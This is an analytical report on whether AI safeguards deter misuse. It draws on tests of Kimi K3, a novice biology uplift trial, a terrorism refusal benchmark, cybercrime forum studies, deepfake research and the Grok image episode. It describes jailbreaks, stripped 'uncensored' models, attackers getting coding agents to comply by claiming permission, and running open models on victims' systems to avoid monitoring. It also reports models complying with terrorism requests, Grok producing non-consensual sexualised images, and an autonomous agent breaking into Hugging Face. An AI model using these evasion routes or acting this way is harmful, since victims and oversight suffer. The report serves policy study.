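When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting hacking tasks, so the evasion effort for those tasks was close to zero. The model was limited by its ability instead. On 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser engine into working attacks, it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

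### Novices and hosted models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants worked either with access to leading hosted models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, or with only the internet. Ten of the 57 participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between the two conditions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and usually did one long task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

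Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Despite the models' safeguards, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

This is some of the most direct evidence on how safeguards affect non-experts, and it isn't encouraging, but it doesn't give a deterred share of 10%. The participants were answering test questions for researchers, not planning an attack, so many of their requests may have been ones that a well-designed safeguard should allow. They could also switch to another model when one refused. They were at work, and most of those doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, including for time spent dealing with refusals. Someone acting alone, and perhaps nervous, might have stopped after a refusal.

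The trial also didn't measure how much time the safeguards added. Measuring that would require another group of novices using the same models without safeguards. If that group finished a task in six hours and the group with safeguards took seven, the evasion effort would be about an hour. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether novices who got wrong answers had met a refusal, misunderstood a good answer or asked the wrong question. Poor use of the models was probably a large part of the problem, because the models often did better on their own than when a novice used them.

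Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, piloted in July 2026, measures refusals more directly. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned the user but still supplied the material. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. Compliance rates ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the user's stated purpose. Two model copies with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

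Each request in the pilot was a single question with no follow-up, so the 57% refusal rate describes only first attempts. How much it deters someone depends on what they do next. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of refusal, someone prepared to make five attempts would have only a 6% chance of being refused every time. Real refusals aren't independent, because some topics are better protected than others. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about topics such as avoiding detection. At an 80% refusal rate, even five independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

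### Which results carry over to open weights

Tests of hosted models often measure refusals, filters and account bans together, but only the refusals come with the weights.

Suppose expert testers need eight hours to get past a hosted model's refusals, filters and bans, but only 20 minutes to get past the refusals alone. If the developer publishes the weights, the same experts would need at most 20 minutes for the same request, and could need less if removing the refusals altogether is quicker. A report of expert hours is useful for a release decision only if it separates the time spent on the model from the time spent on filters and bans.

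If people easily get past a hosted model's safeguards, those safeguards would be no harder to get past after the developer published the weights. This inference is safer than assuming that safeguards that are hard to get past on a hosted model would stay that way. The novice trial is therefore more informative about open weights than if most participants had struggled.

The terrorism benchmark's results apply fairly well to people who use an open-weight model as released. For people who find a copy with the safeguards removed, only the results from the two such copies in the benchmark apply. The filtering experiments need no adjustment for hosting, because the researchers worked directly with the weights.

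### Expert hours and novice effort

An expert's time is a poor estimate of a novice's, and the error can go either way.

The time an expert takes to remove a safeguard doesn't show how much longer novices would take or how many would never finish. If an expert removes a safeguard in an hour but only three in ten opportunistic misusers could do it at all, the safeguard would stop at least 70% of those who had to do it themselves. Learning what software to use, renting a suitable computer and working out why nothing runs may take a beginner much longer than the removal itself.

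The number of training steps needed to undo a safeguard is a poor guide to how much casual misuse it prevents, because most of the difficulty comes before the first step. O'Brien and colleagues observe that somebody who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands more. A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 100 may therefore deter few additional people, unless it also forces them to find data that they can't easily get.

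But expert testers sometimes have a harder task than the misusers they stand in for. They may have to find a method that works for every harmful request, while a misuser might want only one answer. They may also start from nothing, while a misuser can copy someone else's work or ask another AI model for help with the technical steps. As AI models get better at programming, the difference in how long experts and novices take will probably shrink.

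Skill also has more than one dimension in Zhang's taxonomy. To restore what a filter removed, a person has to both recognise good material on the subject and know how to train a model. Filtering therefore adds the most difficulty for people with only one of these skills, and tests by a team that has both will not measure this effect.

The most useful test would recruit people who resemble likely misusers, give them a harmless stand-in for the forbidden task, and record how many succeed, how many give up, and how long they take.

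### Durable safeguards in a release model

Commey compares open release with and without safeguards. The harm from sophisticated adversaries cancels out in this comparison unless a durable safeguard withholds part of the capability from them, either permanently or until they restore it.

This reference's own extension of the straight-line version shows how much that could be worth. Let κ be the share of the adversaries' gain that the safeguard withholds and τ the number of years before they restore it. During that time they may also find a substitute, at rate λ. The value of the safeguard's effect on these adversaries is then

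ακq_S ∫₀^τ e^(−(ρ+λ)t) dt = ακq_S [1 − e^(−(ρ+λ)τ)]/(ρ + λ)

At Commey's baseline, q_S is 1.10, ρ is 0.35 and λ is 0.95. Suppose α is 1 and the safeguard withholds half the capability, so κ is 0.5.

| Time until adversaries restore the capability | Value of the safeguard's effect on them |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0015 |
| 1 month | 0.04 |
| 6 months | 0.20 |
| 1 year | 0.31 |
| Never | 0.42 |

Even a permanent reduction is worth only 0.42, because most adversaries would find a substitute within a couple of years anyway. By comparison, ordinary safeguards were worth 0.51 in total in the earlier worked example.

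The filtering experiments suggest that current methods belong near the top of the table when the data is easy to get. Spending $80 and a day of computing would not delay a state agency. Collecting specialist data might take weeks or months, but no experiment has measured this. The values would also be lower if adversaries could give the filtered model the missing documents.

Defenders may also lose help from the model. If filtering removes half of the direct help it gives them and they never restore it, the loss is 0.45, using Commey's baseline figures and setting β to 1. That slightly exceeds the gain from permanently denying adversaries half of their direct help. If adversaries restore theirs within a month and defenders never retrain the model, filtering is clearly harmful. This is a serious possibility in hacking, but in biology most legitimate users probably have little need for the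 removed material. If defenders lose only 5% of the model's help, delaying adversaries by about a month is enough to offset the loss.

These figures leave out opportunistic misusers, and filtering may help more against them. Ordinary stripped copies no longer refuse requests, but they would still lack the filtered-out knowledge until someone with the necessary data retrained the model and shared the result. Filtering could therefore make δ fade more slowly than it does when refusals are the only barrier. Raising the long-run average of δ by ten percentage points would be worth about 0.18 at the baseline, as much as keeping half of the capability from sophisticated adversaries for five months.

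## Have safeguards slowed cybercriminals?

Tests can measure how much effort safeguards add, but can't show how criminals respond. The largest study of their response, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), searched CrimeBB for signs that AI was changing cybercrime. CrimeBB is a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels.

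The title refers to two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", AI agents do the work of a criminal gang, and anyone can buy them as a package. In "vibercrime", coding assistants make existing crimes somewhat easier without changing the cybercrime business much. Hughes and colleagues found modest signs of both but no upheaval. They concluded that safeguards create useful friction for beginners but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

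The conclusion about motivated attackers is hard to dispute. The conclusion about beginners is plausible, but the evidence is mostly about hosted models, and it is difficult to tell whether safeguards deterred beginners or they simply lacked the skill.

### Reading the forums

The researchers searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. That left 97,895 threads, too many to read.

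Two researchers analysed 3,203 forum discussions. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics that a computer program had identified. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had flagged the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About four-fifths of the flagged threads were relevant, but on their own they were misleading because most were about coding, while the other samples showed that different uses of AI were far more common. The study is therefore better at describing what people said about AI than at measuring how common each behavior was. It does not report the share of users who gave up after a refusal.

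An update extended the search to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 threads for the update, 548 of which the language model had flagged, so it depends even more heavily on discussions of coding.

### Services sold as unrestricted AI

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised chatbots with no safeguards, often claiming they had been retrained on hacking material. Hughes and colleagues call these services "Dark AI". WormGPT is the best-known example.

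Forum users were curious about the tools but seldom reported getting much done with them. They mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and complained that the tools couldn't produce usable code without expert guidance. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. Interest declined from early 2024. Hughes and colleagues also cite an analysis of 160 forum threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which found very little successful use of custom criminal models.

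Many of these services added little to somebody else's AI model. When one much-publicised service closed, its apparent developers said it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that anyone could use. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are abusing LLMs to help them with hacking activities* reports that later WormGPT variants ran on Grok and on models from Mistral. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial services.

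Some services sell access to a model whose safeguards the seller has already bypassed, so customers don't have to get past them. If the service depends on a hosted model, the provider can cut off every customer at once by closing the seller's accounts. This doesn't work against a service that runs on downloaded weights.

The decline in discussion doesn't by itself show that Dark AI failed. Threads about using AI to write articles for spam websites also became less common, and Hughes and colleagues interpret that as a sign of success, because people stop discussing a method once it works. The argument that Dark AI failed depends on what people wrote about it, which was mostly unenthusiastic. The topic counts are also incomplete, because the sorting program couldn't assign 43.7% of the threads on six forum boards devoted to AI to any topic.

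### Short-lived jailbreaks and weak local models

As interest in Dark AI faded, forum users concentrated on jailbreaking mainstream models. This worked well at first, but after late 2024 users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. By mid-2026 the methods had become more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that AI companies' countermeasures were fairly successful.

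Some users turned to open models they could run themselves. A jailbreak that works on one of these models keeps working because the model is "frozen in time". But users found open models much less capable and slower than hosted ones, and running them took substantial hardware.

Hughes and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that safeguards add friction to large-scale use by beginners. Part of their argument is that many schemes on the forums depend on volume and make very little money, sometimes only a few hundred dollars a week. A scheme that earns $300 a week loses money if its operator has to spend $350 a week replacing jailbreaks and banned accounts, though a ransomware gang could easily afford the same expense.

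That argument depends on users having to bypass the safeguards repeatedly. Suppose a jailbreak for a hosted model takes three hours to find and works for a week. Someone who needs the model all year will spend 156 hours on jailbreaks, while a user of an open-weight model might spend three hours once. If people's time budgets are exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 hours, the hosted model's safeguards stop 79% of those who would otherwise have succeeded, and the open-weight model's safeguards stop 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why friction on hosted models is weak evidence of friction on open-weight ones.

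### How much of the low use is deterrence?

Dark AI services were supposed to answer anything, but beginners still got little from them. By rough comparison, removing the safeguards from a mainstream model would probably have made no difference to many of these beginners either.

Suppose 100 beginners try to write malware with an AI model. Five would succeed with an unrestricted model and two with a safeguarded one. The safeguards would cause only three of the 98 failures. The deterred share would be three of the five who would otherwise have succeeded, or 60%. A researcher reading the forums would see complaints from some of the 98 but couldn't tell which of them the safeguards had stopped.

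Forum users often blamed their failures on a lack of skill. One explained that people who don't understand basic code can't tell which part has broken or even ask the AI to fix it. Another posted a guide to hiding malware from antivirus software with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. An experienced user replied that if this was the next generation of malware, security analysts would only need to work an hour a day.

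Beginners also had less need for AI than an outsider might expect. The forums offer ready-made scripts, and criminals sell services such as attacks that knock a website offline, so a person can commit many cybercrimes without writing any code. Someone who gives up on an AI model may carry out the same attack with an old script, in which case the safeguard has reduced misuse of AI but not crime. In Commey's terms, the beginner has a substitute, so the harm falls outside m_O, the opportunistic misuse that safeguards could prevent.

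Some beginners were looking for company and standing rather than a tutor. They got these by learning from other hackers, and a chatbot couldn't provide them.

Forum users adopted AI most for tasks that models have little reason to refuse, as much of the work takes only ordinary text and pictures. They made money, or tried to, from spam blogs, quickly written e-books, social media bots and chat messages for romance scams. Safeguards may have steered people towards these uses, but these trades relied heavily on automation long before ChatGPT, so they would probably have adopted AI early anyway.

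Still, safeguards clearly cause some friction. People wouldn't keep asking for new jailbreaks or help evading bans if safeguards never got in their way. The forum evidence makes it likely that the deterred share δ for hosted models is above zero, but it doesn't show whether δ is closer to 0.1 or 0.6.

### What kept criminals away from open models

Forum users' main complaints about open models were about quality, speed and hardware, not refusals.

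Other observers describe similar obstacles. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* found that uncensored models running on users' own computers were popular with criminals, but that the larger, generally better ones needed more computing power. In July 2026 Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required significant expertise and computing power (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026)).

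None of these obstacles is a safeguard, so the forums provide little evidence that default safeguards on open weights deter much hacking, even if safeguards on hosted models do.

The study is also poorly suited to tracking the use of open models. It counts the names of six hosted products (ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity) and WormGPT. The 2026 update adds no findings about open models.

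Open models have improved since many of those complaints, and the best are now only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. According to Lawfare, attackers can't just ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but expert users are already working faster with them. As open models become better substitutes, the safeguards on hosted models will deter less misuse, because criminals who are refused will lose less by switching.

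Criminals were still willing to pay for hosted models in 2026. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google found underground prices for AI accounts and developer credentials had more than doubled that year. If free open models met the same needs, buyers would have less reason to pay. But higher prices don't necessarily mean that safeguards and bans were working better, since growing demand could also have raised prices.

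### Criminals outside the public forums

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups, people who talk only in private, and government hackers. Successful criminals also have little reason to explain their methods to strangers.

Hughes and colleagues answer that useful techniques would eventually produce a visible market in tools and guides, as earlier techniques did. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon said that by July 2026 underground marketplaces were selling jailbroken models, custom models and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier. Google had already said in late 2025 that the market for criminal AI tools had lowered the barrier for less skilled attackers. But sellers' advertisements are weak evidence that the tools help attackers, because forums were full of advertisements for Dark AI when hardly anyone was reporting good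 results from it.

Records that attackers left behind by accident give a better view of what they do. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs of attackers' prompts that Cisco's Talos security team recovered from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Safeguards had provided little protection. Most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques, often just by saying they had permission.

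This seems to contradict the forum complaints about scarce jailbreaks, perhaps because the two groups wanted different things. Forum users often wanted a trick that would work on many requests and that they could share or sell, while the attackers in the logs needed an answer to their current request. The logs also come from people Talos had identified as malicious, so they probably omit anyone who gave up at the first refusal and never attacked anybody.

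Talos agrees with Hughes and colleagues that skill matters a great deal. Novices built malicious tools, but the tools did little and the novices struggled to improve them. Advanced users built far more sophisticated tools.

One case, however, is evidence against the idea that AI helps only experts. A French-speaking hacker used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The system scanned 9,180 computers and took credentials and source code from 54 (Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026)). Cisco judged the hacker to be a novice-to-intermediate software developer, more skilled than many forum beginners but much less skilled than a professional team.

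Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its examples from December 2025 to August 2026 include a hacktivist and several individual criminals who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. One group used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. All of these attackers used a hosted service with safeguards and monitoring, so the cases are evidence against strong deterrence there. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it describes what the attackers achieved more clearly than what they could do before.

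### Documented use of open-weight models

There are fewer published cases involving open-weight models, and several leave out details that matter for estimating deterrence.

The most relevant evidence comes from the Talos logs, in which an attacker abandoned a model that had safeguards, switched to an uncensored version, and completed the task without any refusals. This kind of switching makes δ fade. However, the case involves only one person, and the published account doesn't say how long the switch took or how skilled the attacker was.

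In September 2026, Google reported that UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, appeared to have installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this let the group use its victims' computing power. It also kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial AI services, according to SiliconANGLE, which describes the activity as "suspected". If Google is right, the group did not need its own hardware to run the model.

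Some malware also calls on AI models while it runs. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* summarises a November 2025 Google report on at least five such malware families. They used models including Google's hosted Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, and the groups involved included Russia's APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069.

Google has since described wider use. It found that attackers use both commercial and open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities, build prototype exploits and develop malware, according to SecurityBrief Asia. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November 2026, state and criminal groups were increasingly using systems in which several AI agents work together. That development came after the forum study's July cut-off.

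Many of the named users are government hackers or established criminal groups. Commey's model assumes that default safeguards don't stop such people, so these cases fit almost any value of δ. To test the claim about beginners, investigators would need to find unskilled people causing harm with open-weight models and record whether they used a copy with its safeguards removed.

Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It didn't believe they had used Gemini but didn't identify another model, so the case may or may not have involved open-weight misuse.

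### What case reports can show about frequency

A single documented case of a criminal switching to an uncensored model shows that this happens. Several cases can also show how attackers get past a barrier, as with UNC6508's use of stolen computing power. Estimating a rate from such cases is much harder, because nobody knows how many people tried or how many incidents investigators missed.

Investigators are probably more likely to miss misuse of privately run models than of hosted ones. A provider can search its own records for misuse of a hosted model, but a privately run model may leave nothing for investigators to find. UNC6508's activity was unusual because it took place on its victims' systems, where investigators could look for it.

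Suppose providers detect one in five cases of misuse of their hosted models, while investigators detect one in a hundred cases involving privately run open-weight models. If published reports contain 95 hosted cases and five open-weight ones, the real totals would be 475 hosted and 500 open-weight. Open-weight misuse would be slightly more common despite making up only 5% of the reports. These detection rates are invented, and no published rates are available.

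Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments with AI as a major trend. They give this as a reason for gathering their own evidence from the forums, but it applies equally to a company's claims that its safeguards are working.

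Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), which covers more than notable cases, found that AI-enabled threats became more visible in early 2026, but that most of the activity added to existing methods rather than replacing them. This fits the forum evidence, though the report doesn't separate hosted models from open ones.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, found the others good enough, or misused Fable and Mythos without being noticed.

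Case reports are least informative about the people whom safeguards stopped, because someone who gives up leaves no victim to investigate. Reports of successful attacks by 100 people would look the same whether 100 people would have succeeded without safeguards (δ = 0) or 1,000 would have (δ = 0.9).

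## Have safeguards limited abusive image generation with open models?

Forum users who wanted help with hacking often found open models too weak or too slow. Those complaints apply much less to image models. Capable open-weight image models have been public since Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022. It came with a filter against sexual images, but people running the model on their own computers could switch it off. Making a fake nude also takes far less work than a cyberattack. The time-budget calculation suggests that removable safeguards deter misuse most when the misuse is otherwise quick. If so, they should have a noticeable effect on abusive image generation.

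Misuse is also common enough to count, but it is much harder to count the people who gave up on it. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using AI to make sexual images of classmates, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026).

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the charity's latest figures on AI-made child sexual abuse imagery. The charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

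The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that some producers switched to video after several open video models came out in 2025. It also warns that the totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts record an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably miss some of the most realistic material.

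The Internet Watch Foundation says open models "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders. The charity bases this judgement on watching offender forums, and it does not break down the 8,029 items by type of model. Some dark-web forums ban members who use hosted tools, because a provider could identify them. Monitoring by providers therefore seems to deter this group from using hosted models, but it pushes them towards open ones, which nobody monitors.

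These offenders are a poor guide to casual misusers. Some use methods that take months to master, so a filter that takes an hour to remove would hardly matter to them. Their output shows that removable safeguards don't stop committed people, which Commey's model already assumes, but it is little help in estimating the deterred share, δ.

### Ready-made models of real people

Most people who want a fake image of a particular person don't have to modify a model themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These variants were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some depicted people who were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

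They also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of abusive images, because one download could produce thousands of images or none, and not all of them would be sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". However, Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual tags.

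The number of uploaders is more informative about deterrence. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the celebrity variants, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader, and one account uploaded 975 of them. As with stripped copies of language models, a few people did the skilled work for everyone else. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open model called Flux appeared. The timing suggests that quality and ease of customisation drove the growth, since people could already run open models without filters.

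Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of image-making tools on the forum 4chan rose briefly that July and August, which might mean that users had moved there to share such models. But their data begin on 9 June, after the removal, so they don't show how common these mentions were before it. During the study, 4chan users shared 156 add-on files for depicting 141 female celebrities.

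The closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos, in the same month provides better evidence of displacement. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such material. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how much fake imagery people would have posted if neither event had happened. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three, although on one site the increase had started before either event.

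This is evidence against a general collapse in sharing, but it doesn't show that the other sites fully replaced the one that closed. The study measured posts and requests, not how many images people made in private.

### Filtering a later version

Stability AI also tried a more durable safeguard by filtering sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained about the results, and the company loosened the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. Version 1.5, released in October without this filtering, stayed available.

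Hawkins and colleagues report that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face more than two years later. It and a later model, Stable Diffusion XL, were the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion there, ahead of 2.0 and 2.1.

People had other reasons to prefer version 1.5, such as its modest hardware needs and the many add-ons made for it, so its popularity doesn't prove that they were avoiding the filtering. But anyone who wanted sexual images could use version 1.5 for free, and it was adequate for the purpose. Filtering the new version could therefore deter only people who didn't know about the old one, while still restricting legitimate users, such as artists who draw nudes. Filtering would have had a better chance of working in the first capable release, when there was no earlier model to use instead.

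### People who pay someone else

Despite these totals, Hughes and colleagues think that safeguards had at least some success in creating a skill barrier. They infer this from services they found while studying cybercrime forums. In spring 2023, one seller offered fake nudes of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Few people would have paid for such images if making them had been easy.

There was clearly a barrier, but safeguards may have been a small part of it. Customers also didn't have to find a suitable computer, install the software or learn to get a convincing result. Many would probably have paid a dollar to skip these steps even if the model had come with no filter. The advertisement gives the seller's price but not the number of buyers.

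The seller had already dealt with any safeguards, so the customer's evasion effort was only a message and a dollar.

In 2025, Medeiros and colleagues found a similar division of labour in 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit. On 4chan, three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let people make images on their own. Reddit had more advertising for commercial "nudify" apps, which make the images for the customer. The researchers identified 54 of these apps.

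Many people on 4chan asked others to make an image for them. Only 62 of 17,702 such requests (0.4%) got a response. The true share is probably higher, because the automated labelling missed some posts and people could send images privately. Even so, many people seem to want these images but can't or won't make them themselves. The data don't show how many of them gave up and how many used an app instead.

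Some users who lacked the skill to make abusive images later learned it, so the skill barrier only delayed them. Of 172 named users who posted images they had made, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually as participants in the conversation. Of those 71, 40 had earlier been in contact with someone who gave out instructions or tools. Named users wrote fewer than 5% of the posts, so they may not be typical.

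### What happened when Grok made it easy

In late 2025, Grok, a mass-market hosted AI model built into the social network X, removed most of the effort still needed to make and spread a fake image of someone. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps this had usually taken: finding a tool, getting a photo of the person, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photo with a request, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

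Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. For comparison, MrDeepfakes hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though videos are harder to make than images and nobody knows how many images people were already making in private.

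Open models had been free for more than three years by then. The surge suggests that many people were willing to make such images but not to install a model or look for a specialist app.

But publicity changed as well as the effort required. The surge began when Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X and makes Grok, posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Some users were probably joining a public craze and would never have looked for a private tool. Many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear, which is milder than what nudify apps sell, so the people who made them may overlap only partly with the users of those apps.

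### After the restrictions

On 8 January 2026 X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X announced that Grok's X account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said, in a statement quoted by DW, that it was blocking such images in places where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In February Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

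Fontana and colleagues have the best figures for the period after the restrictions. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse. A person checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share is 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

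The next table lists this alongside earlier estimates, including one from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as reported by Conger and colleagues.

| Period | Estimate by | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | AI Forensics | images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 29 December – 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
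| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| 19 February – 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | conversations where a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and got it | 3% |

The last row uses a much narrower definition than the others, so the restrictions didn't necessarily cut abuse by more than nine-tenths. But missing images can't explain the difference. Fontana and colleagues couldn't retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, and even if all of those had been abusive, the share would have been below 6%. Abuse seems likely to have fallen a lot, though the exact amount is uncertain.

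Much of the remaining abuse came from a small group of repeat users. Of the 839 users behind the 1,526 cases, 170 appeared more than once and were responsible for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth. This pattern would fit extra effort discouraging casual users first and leaving a persistent minority, but there are no matching figures for early January, so the abuse may have been just as concentrated before.

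Within a few weeks, X introduced a paywall and new refusals, several governments opened investigations, and the craze had time to fade. Paying also made users easier to identify. The effects of these changes can't be separated because no comparable group of users kept the old version. The January restrictions also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could keep making these images in private.

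More importantly for open weights, Grok is a hosted tool, so X could change the rules for every user of its Grok account at once. The episode is therefore evidence that friction can matter a great deal to casual misusers, but not that a removable filter adds enough friction.

### The deterred share for casual image abuse

The work of setting up an open image model was probably much of the barrier to using one, but it doesn't count towards δ. Suppose 1,000 people would make a fake nude if it took a minute, but 900 of them won't install an open model, with or without a filter. If the filter stops 20 of the other 100, δ is 20%.

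Now suppose an app offers the same model with the filter removed. It attracts 500 of the 900 people who wouldn't install anything, and 10 of the 20 whom the filter had stopped. Without the filter, 600 people would succeed, and with it 590 do, so δ falls below 2%.

These numbers are invented, but ready-made variants, paid services and nudify apps do exist, and they spare users the work of getting past the filter. For this kind of misuse, δ for a removable filter is probably well below Commey's baseline of 0.62, and it may be close to zero among people who already know of an app. It could be higher among people who try an ordinary model on impulse and give up after a refusal, but none of these studies measured that group.

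Even a low δ can justify the filter. In Commey's formula, the main drawback of safeguards is lost defensive value, and an image model has little defensive value to lose. Setting this loss to zero, ignoring the doubtful one-off term and keeping the other baseline values gives a break-even δ of about 10%, compared with 41% in the earlier example. The 10% is only a rough guide, since the baseline values weren't chosen for image models. But where many people are tempted to misuse a model and the filter barely inconveniences legitimate users, it can be worth including even if it stops only one casual misuser in ten.

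## How much do safeguards hinder legitimate users?

Defenders get much more from a language model that can find software flaws or investigate a break-in than from an image model, so they can lose more when the language model refuses a request. Commey sets this loss, called the legitimate-use friction f, at 0.13, but only as an illustration. Commey also notes that nobody has measured how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work or how long it takes to get an exception.

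### What f should count

Refusals are only one source of friction, because safeguards can also make a model slightly worse at the requests it accepts. This reference combines the two losses as

f = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − pℓ)

Here p is the share of defensive work, weighted by importance, that the model at first refuses. ℓ is the share of that work's value lost to the refusal, including time spent on workarounds. g is the loss from any general decline in the model's ability.

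Suppose a model refuses 10% of defensive work. If users can get nearly all of that work done by rewording their requests, and rewording loses a tenth of its value (ℓ = 0.1), refusals reduce the model's defensive value by about 1%, compared with 10% if users give up. A 2% decline in general ability would reduce that value twice as much as refusals do in the first case, and a test that only counts refusals would not detect it.

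### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the site processed data. It stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

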